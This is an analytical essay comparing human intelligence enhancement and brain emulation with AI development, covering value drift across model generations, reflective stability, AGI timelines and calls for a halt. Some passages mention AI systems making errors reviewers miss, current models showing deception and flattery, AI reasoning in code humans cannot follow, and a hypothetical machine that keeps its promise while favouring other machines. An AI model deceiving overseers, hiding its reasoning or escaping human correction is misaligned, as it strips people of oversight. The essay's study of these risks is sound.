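Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried about honest mistakes. They consider a plan in which each AI agent helps to align its successor and to produce the evidence that the successor is safe. Nobody can directly measure how a very capable system will behave once it has real power, so researchers have to judge how much to trust indirect evidence. Agents trained for human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents with the same parameters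 and training data will tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same faults. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of the same problem, and compares alignment that passes through model-made data to a photocopy of a photocopy.

Faults that tests cannot detect add up even if the developer corrects all the others. Suppose a quarter of the 1% loss at each step is invisible and the developer repairs the rest. The chain keeps 95% of its values after 20 steps and 78% after 100, and the decline never levels off, though no test along the way detects the loss. More tests of the same kind would not help. The developer would need a new way to detect faults, or would have to start the chain again from people.

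A fixed standard can also become outdated, because people revise their values. Le's full formula accounts for this by including a rate at which the world changes. If people had good reason to revise 1% of their values between one model and the next, a chain that copied the first model perfectly would match only 82% of their values after 20 steps, the same figure as for a chain that lost 1% at each step. Developers could keep up by asking people again, but someone would have to decide whose answers count. *The Alignment Game* (2025), a mathematical study of repeated selection by a model's owner and the public, concludes that even well-meant selection can narrow the range of values and favour whoever selects first.

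The supply of independent human judgement may also shrink. Le's analysis of knowledge considers people who can ask a model instead of finding something out for themselves, and who then write the text that trains the next model. Unless some of them keep finding things out for themselves, later models will have nothing new to learn from. The same could happen with moral questions if people ask a model what is right and publish its answer as their own, because the next developer will collect that answer as fresh human data.

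## Changing an existing mind or making a new one

Hänni ends *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* with the principle that self-improvement generally has many advantages over creating a new mind from scratch. If he is right, the human route is safer because humanity itself would be growing, while AI developers would be handing the future to an unfamiliar mind. The principle is harder to apply than it sounds, because a child born from a selected embryo is also a new mind, and it isn't obvious whether a brain emulation is an old mind or a new one.

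### The argument from continuity

As an analogy for humanity's choice, Hänni asks you to imagine that you have to replace yourself with a more intelligent agent. You could take a course in linear algebra, have gene therapy that changes one genetic variant to a version that better supports learning, or invent a training procedure and use it to create a new mind, perhaps with some of the culture you grew up in. After the course or the therapy, the agent is still you. Judging by how good it would be for the resulting agent to live its life, Hänni thinks the new mind would be a massively worse choice, at least until people understand far better how to make minds. He also finds it plausible that, all things considered, self-improvement will stay the better choice forever.

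The comparison is a little unfair, because a course in linear algebra is one small change and becoming superintelligent would take thousands. It is an open question whether you would still be as much yourself after thousands of such changes as after one.

Hänni argues that a slightly modified humanity should keep fairly good values, and that slow growth lets people think about each change. He also argues that smarter humans would continue projects that people already care about. In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, he mentions research, teaching, families and friendships, and says some of these could extend into the very far future.

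His last reason is the shared environment. Enhanced humans would still be expensive to raise and feed, so a person of average intelligence could probably find useful work for a long time. AI systems, by contrast, might do their research on a server in an internal code that no human can follow. Even if a person could help with a task, explaining it might take more effort than doing it without them.

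Needing the same environment as other people is a reason to favor the human route, but it has little to do with self-improvement. A newborn child needs the same air as everyone else even though its mind is new, and an adult whose existing mind has been emulated doesn't need air.

Small changes are not enough either, because training a neural network also consists of many small changes to an existing system. Hänni himself argues in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* that training mostly finds structures it can build piece by piece, where each piece is already useful. The difference is in how the changes are chosen, since training keeps whatever improves a numerical score, while a person can refuse a change that would make her cleverer but unkind.

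A small change can also affect what someone wants. Some patients with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which mimic the brain chemical dopamine. In a study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of those on these drugs and 7% of the others. The drugs leave a patient's memories, skills and brain structure almost unchanged. So the argument from continuity depends mostly on whether the existing mind can judge each change and whether anyone can reverse a bad one.

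### Three tests for self-improvement

For safety purposes, a change to a mind counts as self-improvement to the extent that most of the mind's structure stays the same, the earlier mind can assess the change, and someone can undo it.

| Case | Does most of the structure stay? | Can the earlier mind assess the change? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a brain implant | Yes | Yes, before and after | Partly |
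| Genetically selected child | There is no earlier individual | Only the parents can, from predictions | No |
| Society educating its young | Yes | Yes, over decades | Partly |
| Brain emulation | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Yes, if a saved earlier copy can run | Yes, while someone controls every copy |
| AI raised on human culture | No, apart from the culture | Its developers can, from outside | Yes, while they hold every copy |

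The adult with an implant comes closest to Hänni's student of linear algebra. She can think it over, try the device and have it switched off, although her brain will keep whatever it learned while the device was on. The case gets less clear as the device does more of the thinking. If most of the growth happens in software, her brain is intact but she has in effect joined a new mind. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests a partial remedy, though no existing device can do it. The software would turn its results back into ordinary brain activity every few layers, so that the user could notice the intermediate steps.

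The selected child is the most likely product of the human route, but she doesn't fit the definition of self-improvement, because she didn't exist before and so nobody improved her. TsviBT counts it as a problem that the baby can't consent, while adults can consent to the other methods. He responds to this by saying that parents could also give her genes that make her exceptionally healthy and sane. That may be good for her, but her parents are still making a new mind from a plan.

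Hänni can answer that humanity is the agent improving itself and the child is one of its parts. A society that educates its young does well on the tests, because most of its members, laws and customs stay the same from one year to the next, and older people have decades to argue with younger ones. But *research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* claims that most change in human values now comes from culture, which alters what people learn from, rather than from evolution of the brain's learning algorithms. A society can therefore pass the tests and keep nearly all its structure while its values change a great deal.

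If humanity is the agent, someone could object that AI systems raised on human culture are also new members of humanity. Hänni accepts that the shared culture counts for something, but says developers would still be replacing how the mind learns and the setting it grows up in, which makes it "some totally new guy". The difference is one of degree, but it is large.

An AI system could also improve itself, but the evidence on this goes against Hänni's principle. In the experiments on chains of models described earlier, traits sometimes grew to an extreme when researchers kept updating the same model, but mostly persisted or faded when each new model started from the original. For current systems, making a new mind from a known starting point may be safer than letting an old one keep changing. Those models had no way to refuse a change, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a mind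 that could refuse.

### How a brain emulation would work

An emulation would start with a scan. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The slicing destroys the brain. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the points where one neuron signals to another. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

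The next step is to turn the map into equations. One of the simplest models gives neuron $i$ a voltage $V_i$ that follows

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t).$$

The voltage drifts back towards a resting level $V_{\text{rest}}$ at a speed set by $\tau$, while signals $s_j$ from other neurons push it up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Modellers estimate the weight $w_{ij}$, the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, partly by counting synapses.

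Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind from a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding. This is impressive for such simple equations, but the weights never change, so the simulated fly can't learn. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a similar model directing a simulated fly body. The map covers the brain but not the nerve cord that moves the legs, so separate software had to produce the steps.

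Mammals are much further off. In April 2025 the American MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, which should help modellers work out how structure determines activity. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in this detail, let alone a human one.

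The last step is to run the model, and the computing power needed depends on how much biological detail the model must include. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that emulating a human brain would take about $10^{18}$ operations a second if simple spiking neurons are enough, $10^{22}$ if detailed electrical behaviour is needed, and $10^{25}$ if the cells' chemistry must be included too. At $10^{15}$ operations a second per chip, that means a thousand, ten million or ten billion chips. An emulation could run far faster than a person only if a fairly simple model is enough or computing becomes much cheaper.

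### Emulation as a safer path

If emulation worked, it would be the only case in the table that passes all three tests. The emulated person would begin with her own memories and values. Before making a change, she could try it on a copy and let her unmodified self judge the result. TsviBT, who doubts the approach, says that running a mind in software would also let researchers read every internal variable, repeat a computation exactly and compare two versions of a component. Developers have the same tools for AI models, but here researchers would apply them to a mind with human values.

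Bostrom makes a similar case in *Superintelligence*. He notes that people would understand emulations better than AI systems, that emulations would inherit human motives, and that the transition to emulations might be slower than an AI intelligence explosion. But he warns that the world would probably still face a later transition to AI.

TsviBT's most basic objection is that modellers know something about processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but very little about those that take more than about five. He says that thinking depends on the slow processes and that most people who work on emulation have enough other problems to deal with. Evidence from the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, supports him. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but when Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded,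 the signals often differed from what the diagram predicted. This was partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse.

It would also be hard to find out what was missing. Researchers can compare a model neuron with a real one, but they don't know how close the match has to be for a whole brain to think normally. They could find out only by running a complete model of the brain, and TsviBT expects such experiments to be extremely expensive.

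Errors in an emulation might affect a person's values more than her memory or reasoning. TsviBT thinks the structures below the cortex carry more of a person's values, and that their cells are more varied, so modelling them accurately would take substantially more scientific work. A team under pressure might get the cortex right and fill in the rest with whatever made the emulation run. The emulation could then remember and reason as well as the original person but care about different things. The team could test memory and reasoning in an afternoon, but the person's friends might need months to notice that her affections had changed. TsviBT therefore rates the danger of distorted values as much higher for emulation, which has to be made to work from nothing, than for other ways of enhancing people, which modify a working human brain.

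Partial success is dangerous too. A model good enough to think but not good enough to be anybody would be a new kind of AGI, and the size of a skull would not limit it. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose also that a world with emulations carries a 10% risk, and that with their help the later transition to AI carries only 15%. The emulation path then has a total risk of

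$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.85 = 23.5\%,$$

which is better than 30%. But if brain research first produces a crude brain-like AI with a 40% risk, the attempt has made things worse. With these invented figures, trying for emulation lowers the overall risk only if the chance of that outcome is below about 39%.

Even perfect copying could cause a problem, because a population's values can shift when some emulations are copied more than others. Suppose a company scans 1,000 people. One is happy to be copied without limit, and her numbers double every month, while each of the others doubles once a year. After a year there are 4,096 copies of her and 1,998 of everyone else. Her copies make up 67% of the population, so its values have shifted sharply towards hers, although no individual has changed their mind. Carl Shulman made a related argument in 2010. He expected competition to favour groups of copies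 whose members would readily sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Emulation removes the technical obstacles to controlling a human mind by inspecting and resetting it, but all the moral obstacles remain. For example, restoring an earlier version of an emulated person means ending the later one, who may have months of new memories and may object strongly.

### When growth reaches the values

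A goal is reflectively stable if a mind that has it, and can change itself, will keep it. A simple reason to expect this of most goals is that a mind judges a proposed change by its current goals. For example, someone who wants to protect her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them.

TsviBT argues in *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* that this reassurance fails for very capable minds.

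1. A highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge.
2. Gaining that knowledge involves deep change, including change to parts that looked fundamental.
3. So much change means that strong forces, the mind's own pursuit of its goals, are acting on everything in it.
4. Under such forces nothing lasts, whether a concept, a constraint or a design, unless something makes it last.
5. Anyone who wants a property to last, such as not killing people, therefore has to know what kind of thing can last and why.

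The pill is an easy case because the person can foresee what it would do. Learning is a harder case because it can change the concepts a person uses to express a goal. A man who has devoted his life to saving souls may learn things that lead him to stop believing in souls. He never decided to give up his goal, but he then has to work out what, if anything, he really wanted.

TsviBT considers a program that constantly revises its beliefs using fixed rules of probability. He denies that this solves the problem, because the design someone can write down isn't the true source of a mind's behaviour, and he expects that what people now regard as the mind's core would probably be overturned fairly soon. A commenter doubts that a very capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from scratch. TsviBT concedes that he has no idea what happens in the limit, but guesses that whatever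 determines the mind's ultimate effects would eventually become stable.

His second and third steps are the least secure. According to one reply, they are not clear enough to analyse. Ordinary people also seem to be a counterexample, since most learn an enormous amount between the ages of ten and forty and still love their families. But people can't edit the emotions that keep them attached, and this may explain their stability as much as wisdom does. Genetically selected children would have the same protection, but emulations and people with advanced implants might not, and AI systems able to retrain themselves would not.

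A chain of approved changes can lead somewhere that nobody would have approved at the start. A mind's values can be represented as a direction, with the mind accepting any change that turns them by no more than 5 degrees. If every change turns them 5 degrees the same way, 18 changes add up to a right angle, even though each version of the mind approved the next. If the changes point in random directions in a space with many dimensions, they add up to only about 21 degrees after 18 steps and 47 after a hundred. Limiting the size of each change therefore protects fairly well against accidents but not against steady pressure, such as competition that always rewards a little more ruthlessness.

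People are also poor at predicting how they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people and found that, at every age, they expected their personality, values and tastes to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the previous ten. This makes the test that the earlier mind can assess a change harder to pass than it looks.

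### Keeping values in place

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* relies mainly on introspection, which it predicts will improve as intelligence grows. Its own warning example is a woman who found that an electrode in her brain produced erotic pleasure and pressed its button until she neglected all her obligations. According to the post, most traps of this kind would probably cripple the mind that falls into them, making them less dangerous to others. The post's greater concern is changes that leave a person fully capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders.

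Introspection may be too unreliable to catch a change in one's own values. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a survey on moral questions and used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Better tools might make people more accurate about themselves, but they might also make people better at explaining values they had never chosen.

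A group could catch what an individual misses. The same post suggests enhancing several people together, so that no one drifts off alone or suffers from having no equals to talk to. This helps when a change affects only one member, but if the same implant slightly dulls everyone's sympathy, the group won't notice because its members will all seem normal to one another.

A commenter on the post proposes leaving an earlier version of a mind behind to examine the modified one and roll back bad changes. This works much better if the modified mind is honest with its examiner. Choosing the examiner is also difficult, because the version just before a change can understand it best but has already absorbed all the earlier drift, while the original has the right values but may be unable to follow its distant successor's thinking. The commenter suggests a chain, in which a very old version gives its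 verdict to an intermediate one that can still redo the later steps. Some version must also be able to revise these rules, or they become a formality, but a mind that can revise them can also weaken them. None of this is available for ordinary enhanced people, because nobody can keep an earlier version of them.

AI developers mostly rely instead on people staying in charge of how a system updates its goals. One person who replied to TsviBT calls this viable but says developers should be more explicit that they are counting on it. Because the people judging the changes are outside the changing mind, their standards don't shift along with it, but this arrangement lasts only as long as they can understand what they are approving.

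The commenter who proposed rollback, and who doubted that kindness alone survives reflection, thinks that most successes, if there are any, would involve a mind that keeps a promise. A promise, unlike kindness, is owed to specific people. The commenter compares keeping it to staying in love with a partner through years of change, but with the added difficulty that an enhanced mind would grow alone, not alongside a partner, and would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be its partners in anything. It is also hard to know whom to trust with such a promise. The post's writer named only Yudkowsky as someone who had shown this kind of commitment, and had no principled way to find others.

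A promise can also fail even if the machine keeps it. The reply to TsviBT that calls human control viable also describes a machine that keeps learning and concludes that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. It could keep its promise to protect humans while giving most of its help to other machines.

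## Whether smarter humans would lower the risk from AI

People can follow both routes at once, so a programme to raise human intelligence would also affect the risk from AI. Enhanced people might solve alignment or persuade everyone else to stop building AGI, but they might also build it sooner. If the faster forecasts are right, AGI will exist before the first enhanced people have grown up, so they will do none of these things.

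### Whether they would arrive in time

In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), TsviBT guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly produce a technique for strong genetic enhancement within five or ten years. The technique would combine laboratory-made eggs and sperm with repeated editing, repeated selection or chromosome selection. Even $1 billion is about a thousandth of what Millidge thinks goes into AI data centres each year, so money is a small obstacle compared with time.

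If the funding arrives in 2027, the technique would be ready between 2032 and 2037. The first enhanced adults would start work between 2052 and 2062, after 20 to 25 years of growing up and education. Millidge's dates are about ten years later, mainly because he allows time for the technology to come into wide use. A commenter who replied to TsviBT expected to wait about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone risked larger changes.

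Forecasts of AGI vary much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a more demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

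| Forecast or target | Date | Enhancement programme funded in 2027, at its fastest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 | second year of laboratory work |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | technique just ready, nobody born |
| Superforecasters' median | 2047 | eldest children about 14 |
| Experts' median | 2050 | eldest children about 17 |

The slow forecasts leave more time before AGI than the last two rows suggest. The institute's experts gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so their answers imply a roughly 60% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) that it will not exist by 2050. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

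The enhanced adults would also need time to do their work. If alignment research took them 15 years, they would finish between 2067 and 2077. The plan can therefore work only if AGI comes very late, governments hold it back for decades, or someone finds a method that works on adults. TsviBT thinks there is quite a substantial chance that there will be enough time for genetic enhancement, and he points out that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster. Yudkowsky doubted in a 2023 interview that there would be time for genetically engineered humans.

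A project that will probably come too late can still be worth funding. If there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives first, the project could still matter in the other 30% of cases, which few other people are preparing for. TsviBT has argued that if every funder backs only work that produces results within ten years, nobody will be ready if AGI takes thirty.

### Calls for a halt

Public demands for a halt grew in autumn 2026. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. A day later, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. More than 60 organisations and experts have also asked for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced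 systems, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

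Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities, with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. They reason that even an AI that follows instructions could become hard to control once people can't understand its decisions. Such a limit would rise if people became more intelligent, so human enhancement could permit more capable machines.

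The enhancement plan needs a ban far longer than any halt a company or government has agreed to. If AGI would otherwise arrive in the early 2030s, the ban would have to last at least 30 years, about 260 times as long as the six-week delay Anthropic announced. If the ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, as assumed earlier, it has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years.

Countries might still have reason to keep to one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by rushing, whatever the other does. In his example, extinction has a 50% chance if your country builds superintelligence, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly. Suppose your country values a surviving world at 100 if it is in charge,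 60 if the rival is, and 80 if neither dominates. These values are invented, as is the assumption that each side has an even chance of winning if both rush. Your country's expected values are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 72 | 24 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 37 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Two countries in this position need to trust each other, and either can make a race more likely just by assuming that the other will break the agreement. Carlsmith admits that a government which doesn't believe in the danger would rush regardless.

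Human enhancement could upset this balance. TsviBT mentions that a country might pursue AGI more urgently if a rival were enhancing its people and keeping the method to itself. In the example, the country might then value the slow world at 50 instead of 80. Holding back would be worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, less than the 50 it would still get from rushing. Anyone who hopes to use a halt for enhancement therefore has a reason to share the technique with the countries that must maintain the halt.

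Carlsmith worries that international restraint would concentrate power, because an authority would have to monitor everyone's computing and decide which research may continue. He also worries about losing ground to authoritarian states. He still wants the world to be able to stop AI development if the evidence warrants it, and he finds some hope in the specialised supply chain for AI chips, which governments could control. But he rejects the view that people who work on AI safety should largely give up technical research and campaign for a halt.

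Enhancing human intelligence would at least give a pause in AI development a purpose. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant said it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using the time. Another hoped that, over decades, genetic engineering could offer the public an alternative to AGI as a vision of progress, with many human geniuses instead of a single inhuman one.

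### Would more intelligence help?

TsviBT argues for enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025, and collects the counterarguments in the second essay. In both, he assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first. He also assumes that enhancement is open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be unfair and impractical.

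His shortest argument uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check against favouring the status quo.

1. Making people less intelligent would not lower existential risk.
2. It is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest one.
3. Raising intelligence would therefore probably lower existential risk.

A commenter on the second essay gives some support to the second step, arguing that our species is only about 250,000 years old and barely intelligent enough to develop technology, so we have no reason to think evolution has stopped at an especially safe level.

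The first step is less obvious than TsviBT suggests. If everyone's IQ fell by 15 points, the number of people above 145 would fall by a factor of about 43, assuming a normal distribution. AI research would slow greatly. Hospitals and governments would also work worse, but someone who thinks AGI will kill everyone might accept that in exchange for a century's delay.

The second essay replies differently to the test, arguing that laws, customs and regulators have adapted to people as they are now, and that a fast rise or fall in intelligence could weaken them. Enhancement could also divide societies, or set countries against one another, when they need to cooperate on AI. These objections concern the speed of change more than higher intelligence itself, and they are weaker if enhancement spreads slowly.

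#### Good outcomes and hard ideas

TsviBT's central argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Building an AI that benefits people takes more knowledge than building one that does great harm, just as surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone with a knife. People trying to build AGI can also fail many times and learn from each failure, because a system that doesn't work kills nobody. People trying to make it safe may get only one real test, so they have to get much further by reasoning, without trial and error. Added intelligence should therefore help them more than it helps the people building AGI.

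But the same reasoning suggests that greater intelligence would also help AI theorists. In his second essay, TsviBT guesses that enhanced people would speed up theoretical AI research more than most other work, because it depends so heavily on very hard ideas. He also considers this kind of AI research the hardest to regulate. Better thinkers would give less direct help to large training runs, but the pay and prestige of that work would attract many of the enhanced people.

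Alignment research may also make worse use of the same talent. The essay gives several reasons for this.

- The most important problems appear only in real AGI, so experiments on weaker systems teach researchers less about them.
- Progress often consists of learning why an approach can't work. Such results combine with one another less easily than a new training method combines with new data.
- A newcomer has to understand most of the known obstacles before contributing, which makes it harder to divide the work among many people.
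- The work needs patience, humility and good judgement, and IQ tests measure these poorly.

The first reason now looks too strong, because the experiments on automated alignment research showed that researchers can learn a lot about deception and flattery from current models. TsviBT would presumably answer that fixing these models teaches researchers little about AGI, and nobody can yet check whether he is right. The third reason matters for policy. If capability research can use many fairly clever people, while alignment gains mostly from a few exceptional ones, then a method that adds six points to millions of children may help the builders of AGI more than those trying to make it safe.

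A race makes the difference matter. Suppose that at today's pace AGI needs $C$ more years of research and alignment needs $A$, and that enhancement multiplies the two speeds by $s_C$ and $s_A$. Alignment is ready first only if

$$\frac{A}{s_A} < \frac{C}{s_C}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{s_A}{s_C} > \frac{A}{C}.$$

If AGI needs 40 years of research and alignment needs 60, human enhancement must speed up alignment research more than 1.5 times as much as AGI research for alignment to come first. If it doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives after 20 years, when alignment is still ten years away. TsviBT adds that an aligned AGI would require most of the advances that make AGI possible, which makes it harder to solve alignment first.

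A halt changes this result much more than enhancement does. If governments cut AGI research to a quarter of its pace, AGI takes 160 years, and ordinary researchers finish the alignment work a century earlier. Enhancement then shortens how long the halt must last. If enhanced people arrive after 30 years and double the pace of alignment research, the work takes 45 years instead of 60.

#### Motives and rules

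TsviBT also expects a more intelligent society to want AGI less. People say they want it for cures, cheap energy and new science, and millions of human geniuses could supply these without the risk of building AGI. He suspects that some bright children turn to AI because school stifled them and their classmates bullied them, though he says the share could be 4% or 40%. A society with more gifted children and more money for their education might treat them better. It would also have more resources to monitor AI companies and negotiate treaties.

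History gives this argument limited support. TsviBT points to centuries in which people became richer, healthier and less violent, but the countries now spending most on AGI are among the richest ever. Enhanced children would grow up hearing about both the danger of AGI and the salaries it pays, as today's researchers did, and many of those researchers chose the salaries. The second essay suggests that AI developers might also hurry if they feared that enhanced people would replace them or shut down their work, a fear they would feel decades before enhancement brought abundance.

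His hopes for regulation depend on wide access to a powerful technology. He argues that if everyone can use it, the majority also gets better at restraining those who take dangerous risks, whereas a few people with exclusive access may escape the rules that everyone else wants.

This advantage could be slow to appear because a lack of brilliant ideas is seldom what holds up a law. Campaigners have to explain the danger to many people, and politicians need time to absorb it and to negotiate, often against well-funded opponents. Enhancement does little to speed this up while most voters and officials were born before it began. AI research, meanwhile, could use the new talent at once. TsviBT compares what might follow to tax evasion and media piracy, where people find ways round the rules faster than officials can close them. He doesn't mention in this argument that those who want rules can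 start now, at least 25 years before the first enhanced adults go into AI research.

TsviBT's general answer to such objections is that if society directs its cleverest people towards dangerous work, that is a separate problem, and solving it will take intelligence too. He also questions the sincerity of critics who say that more intelligence would do harm but don't spend their time investigating why society misuses it. That is unfair, because a person can see that talent goes to the wrong place without knowing how to redirect it. His general answer works only if people redirect the talent before it produces AGI.

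### Able people who ignore the danger

The remaining argument in the first essay is that smarter researchers would recognise the danger sooner. TsviBT compares them to people who saw the first thousand cases of a pandemic, understood exponential growth and were afraid at once. Most leaders of AI companies don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they really understood what they were building. People also deceive themselves more easily about distant, abstract dangers, and understanding a danger better makes it feel concrete. And if many obviously smarter people said that AGI was lethal, an ordinary AI researcher would find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance.

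Events in 2026 suggest that recognising the danger isn't enough to make AI developers hold back. Wang issued his warning while in charge of Meta's AI work, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for limits while continuing to build more capable systems. They may rate the danger lower than TsviBT does. They may also be like the countries in the stag hunt, each of which would hold back if the others did. Smarter people would still need an agreement, though their intelligence could help them design one they can trust.

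Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, made a more direct objection in the comments on the second essay. If his own IQ is 145, he reasons, about 11 million people are more intelligent than he is on the usual bell curve. Almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago one could say that they had never thought about it, but Dai argues that this is no longer an excuse. He concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little for humanity's worst weakness, and it could give strategically incompetent people more and harder problems to handle.

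Others in the thread pointed out that the 11 million assumes a world average IQ of 100. With an average of 90, the figure drops to about one million, and Dai's last estimates, from patchy national data, are six or seven million. The objection holds with any of these numbers, but the test it uses is weaker. A mathematician could reasonably ignore AI risk because he judges it to be small or thinks he has nothing to contribute.

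TsviBT called it a good question and said he was still thinking it through. He expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable, but that the objection made other things more important, such as influencing other traits, through good parenting or more riskily through genetics, and giving enhanced children a culture in which people reason and act well together.

A weak link between intelligence and strategic competence supports both sides of this debate. Suppose a gain of 50 IQ points raises strategic competence by only one standard deviation. The share of people above today's +3 SD level of strategic competence rises from 0.135% to 2.3%, about 17 times as many, which could be a very large benefit. But the share with an IQ above 145 rises from the same 0.135% to about 63%, or about 467 times as many. There would be about 28 people of exceptional intelligence for each strategically exceptional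 person, compared with one today. Whether the world would be safer depends on whether the strategically exceptional people could guide the exceptionally intelligent ones, or at least outvote them.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* illustrates the danger with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless he also gained an adult's self-control. One commenter proposed aiming for wisdom instead and measuring it with a "WQ" test. No such test exists, so geneticists have nothing to build a score from. The commenter thinks wisdom may be easier to teach than intelligence. If so, enhanced children's schooling could matter as much as their genes.

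### Enhanced people as alignment researchers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want enhanced people to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, they propose shutting down the AI companies first. Scientists would then create researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, and they would have years or decades to work on the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most promising of several options but say it is very uncertain whether it would work.

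Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers with alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold and could not tell that they were wrong. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. With superintelligence, the experiment might kill everyone, so researchers have to know in advance whether a design will work. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would notice when they were rationalising, and that their plans would eventually succeed whenever they expected them to.

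A calculation shows why this skill would matter so much. Suppose that 5% of proposed designs are safe, and that reviewers approve 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. The chance that an approved design is safe is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 14\%.$$

If enhanced reviewers approve only 1% of the unsafe designs, the chance that an approved design is safe rises to 83%. This improvement comes only from the reviewers being harder to fool, since their ideas are no better than their predecessors'. Even so, about one approved design in six would be unsafe, which is far too many if the first failure leaves no chance to recover.

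It isn't clear that greater intelligence would make people this hard to fool. The studies described earlier found that the tendency to favour one's own side has little to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that those studies covered ordinary people with political opinions, while their own hope rests on scientists of a kind that has never existed. But then there is no direct evidence for that hope. A programme could gather some by testing its young researchers on hard questions with known answers and checking how often they were right when they felt sure.

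The plan also assumes that the researchers can be trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way AI systems do not, because enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but think it manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

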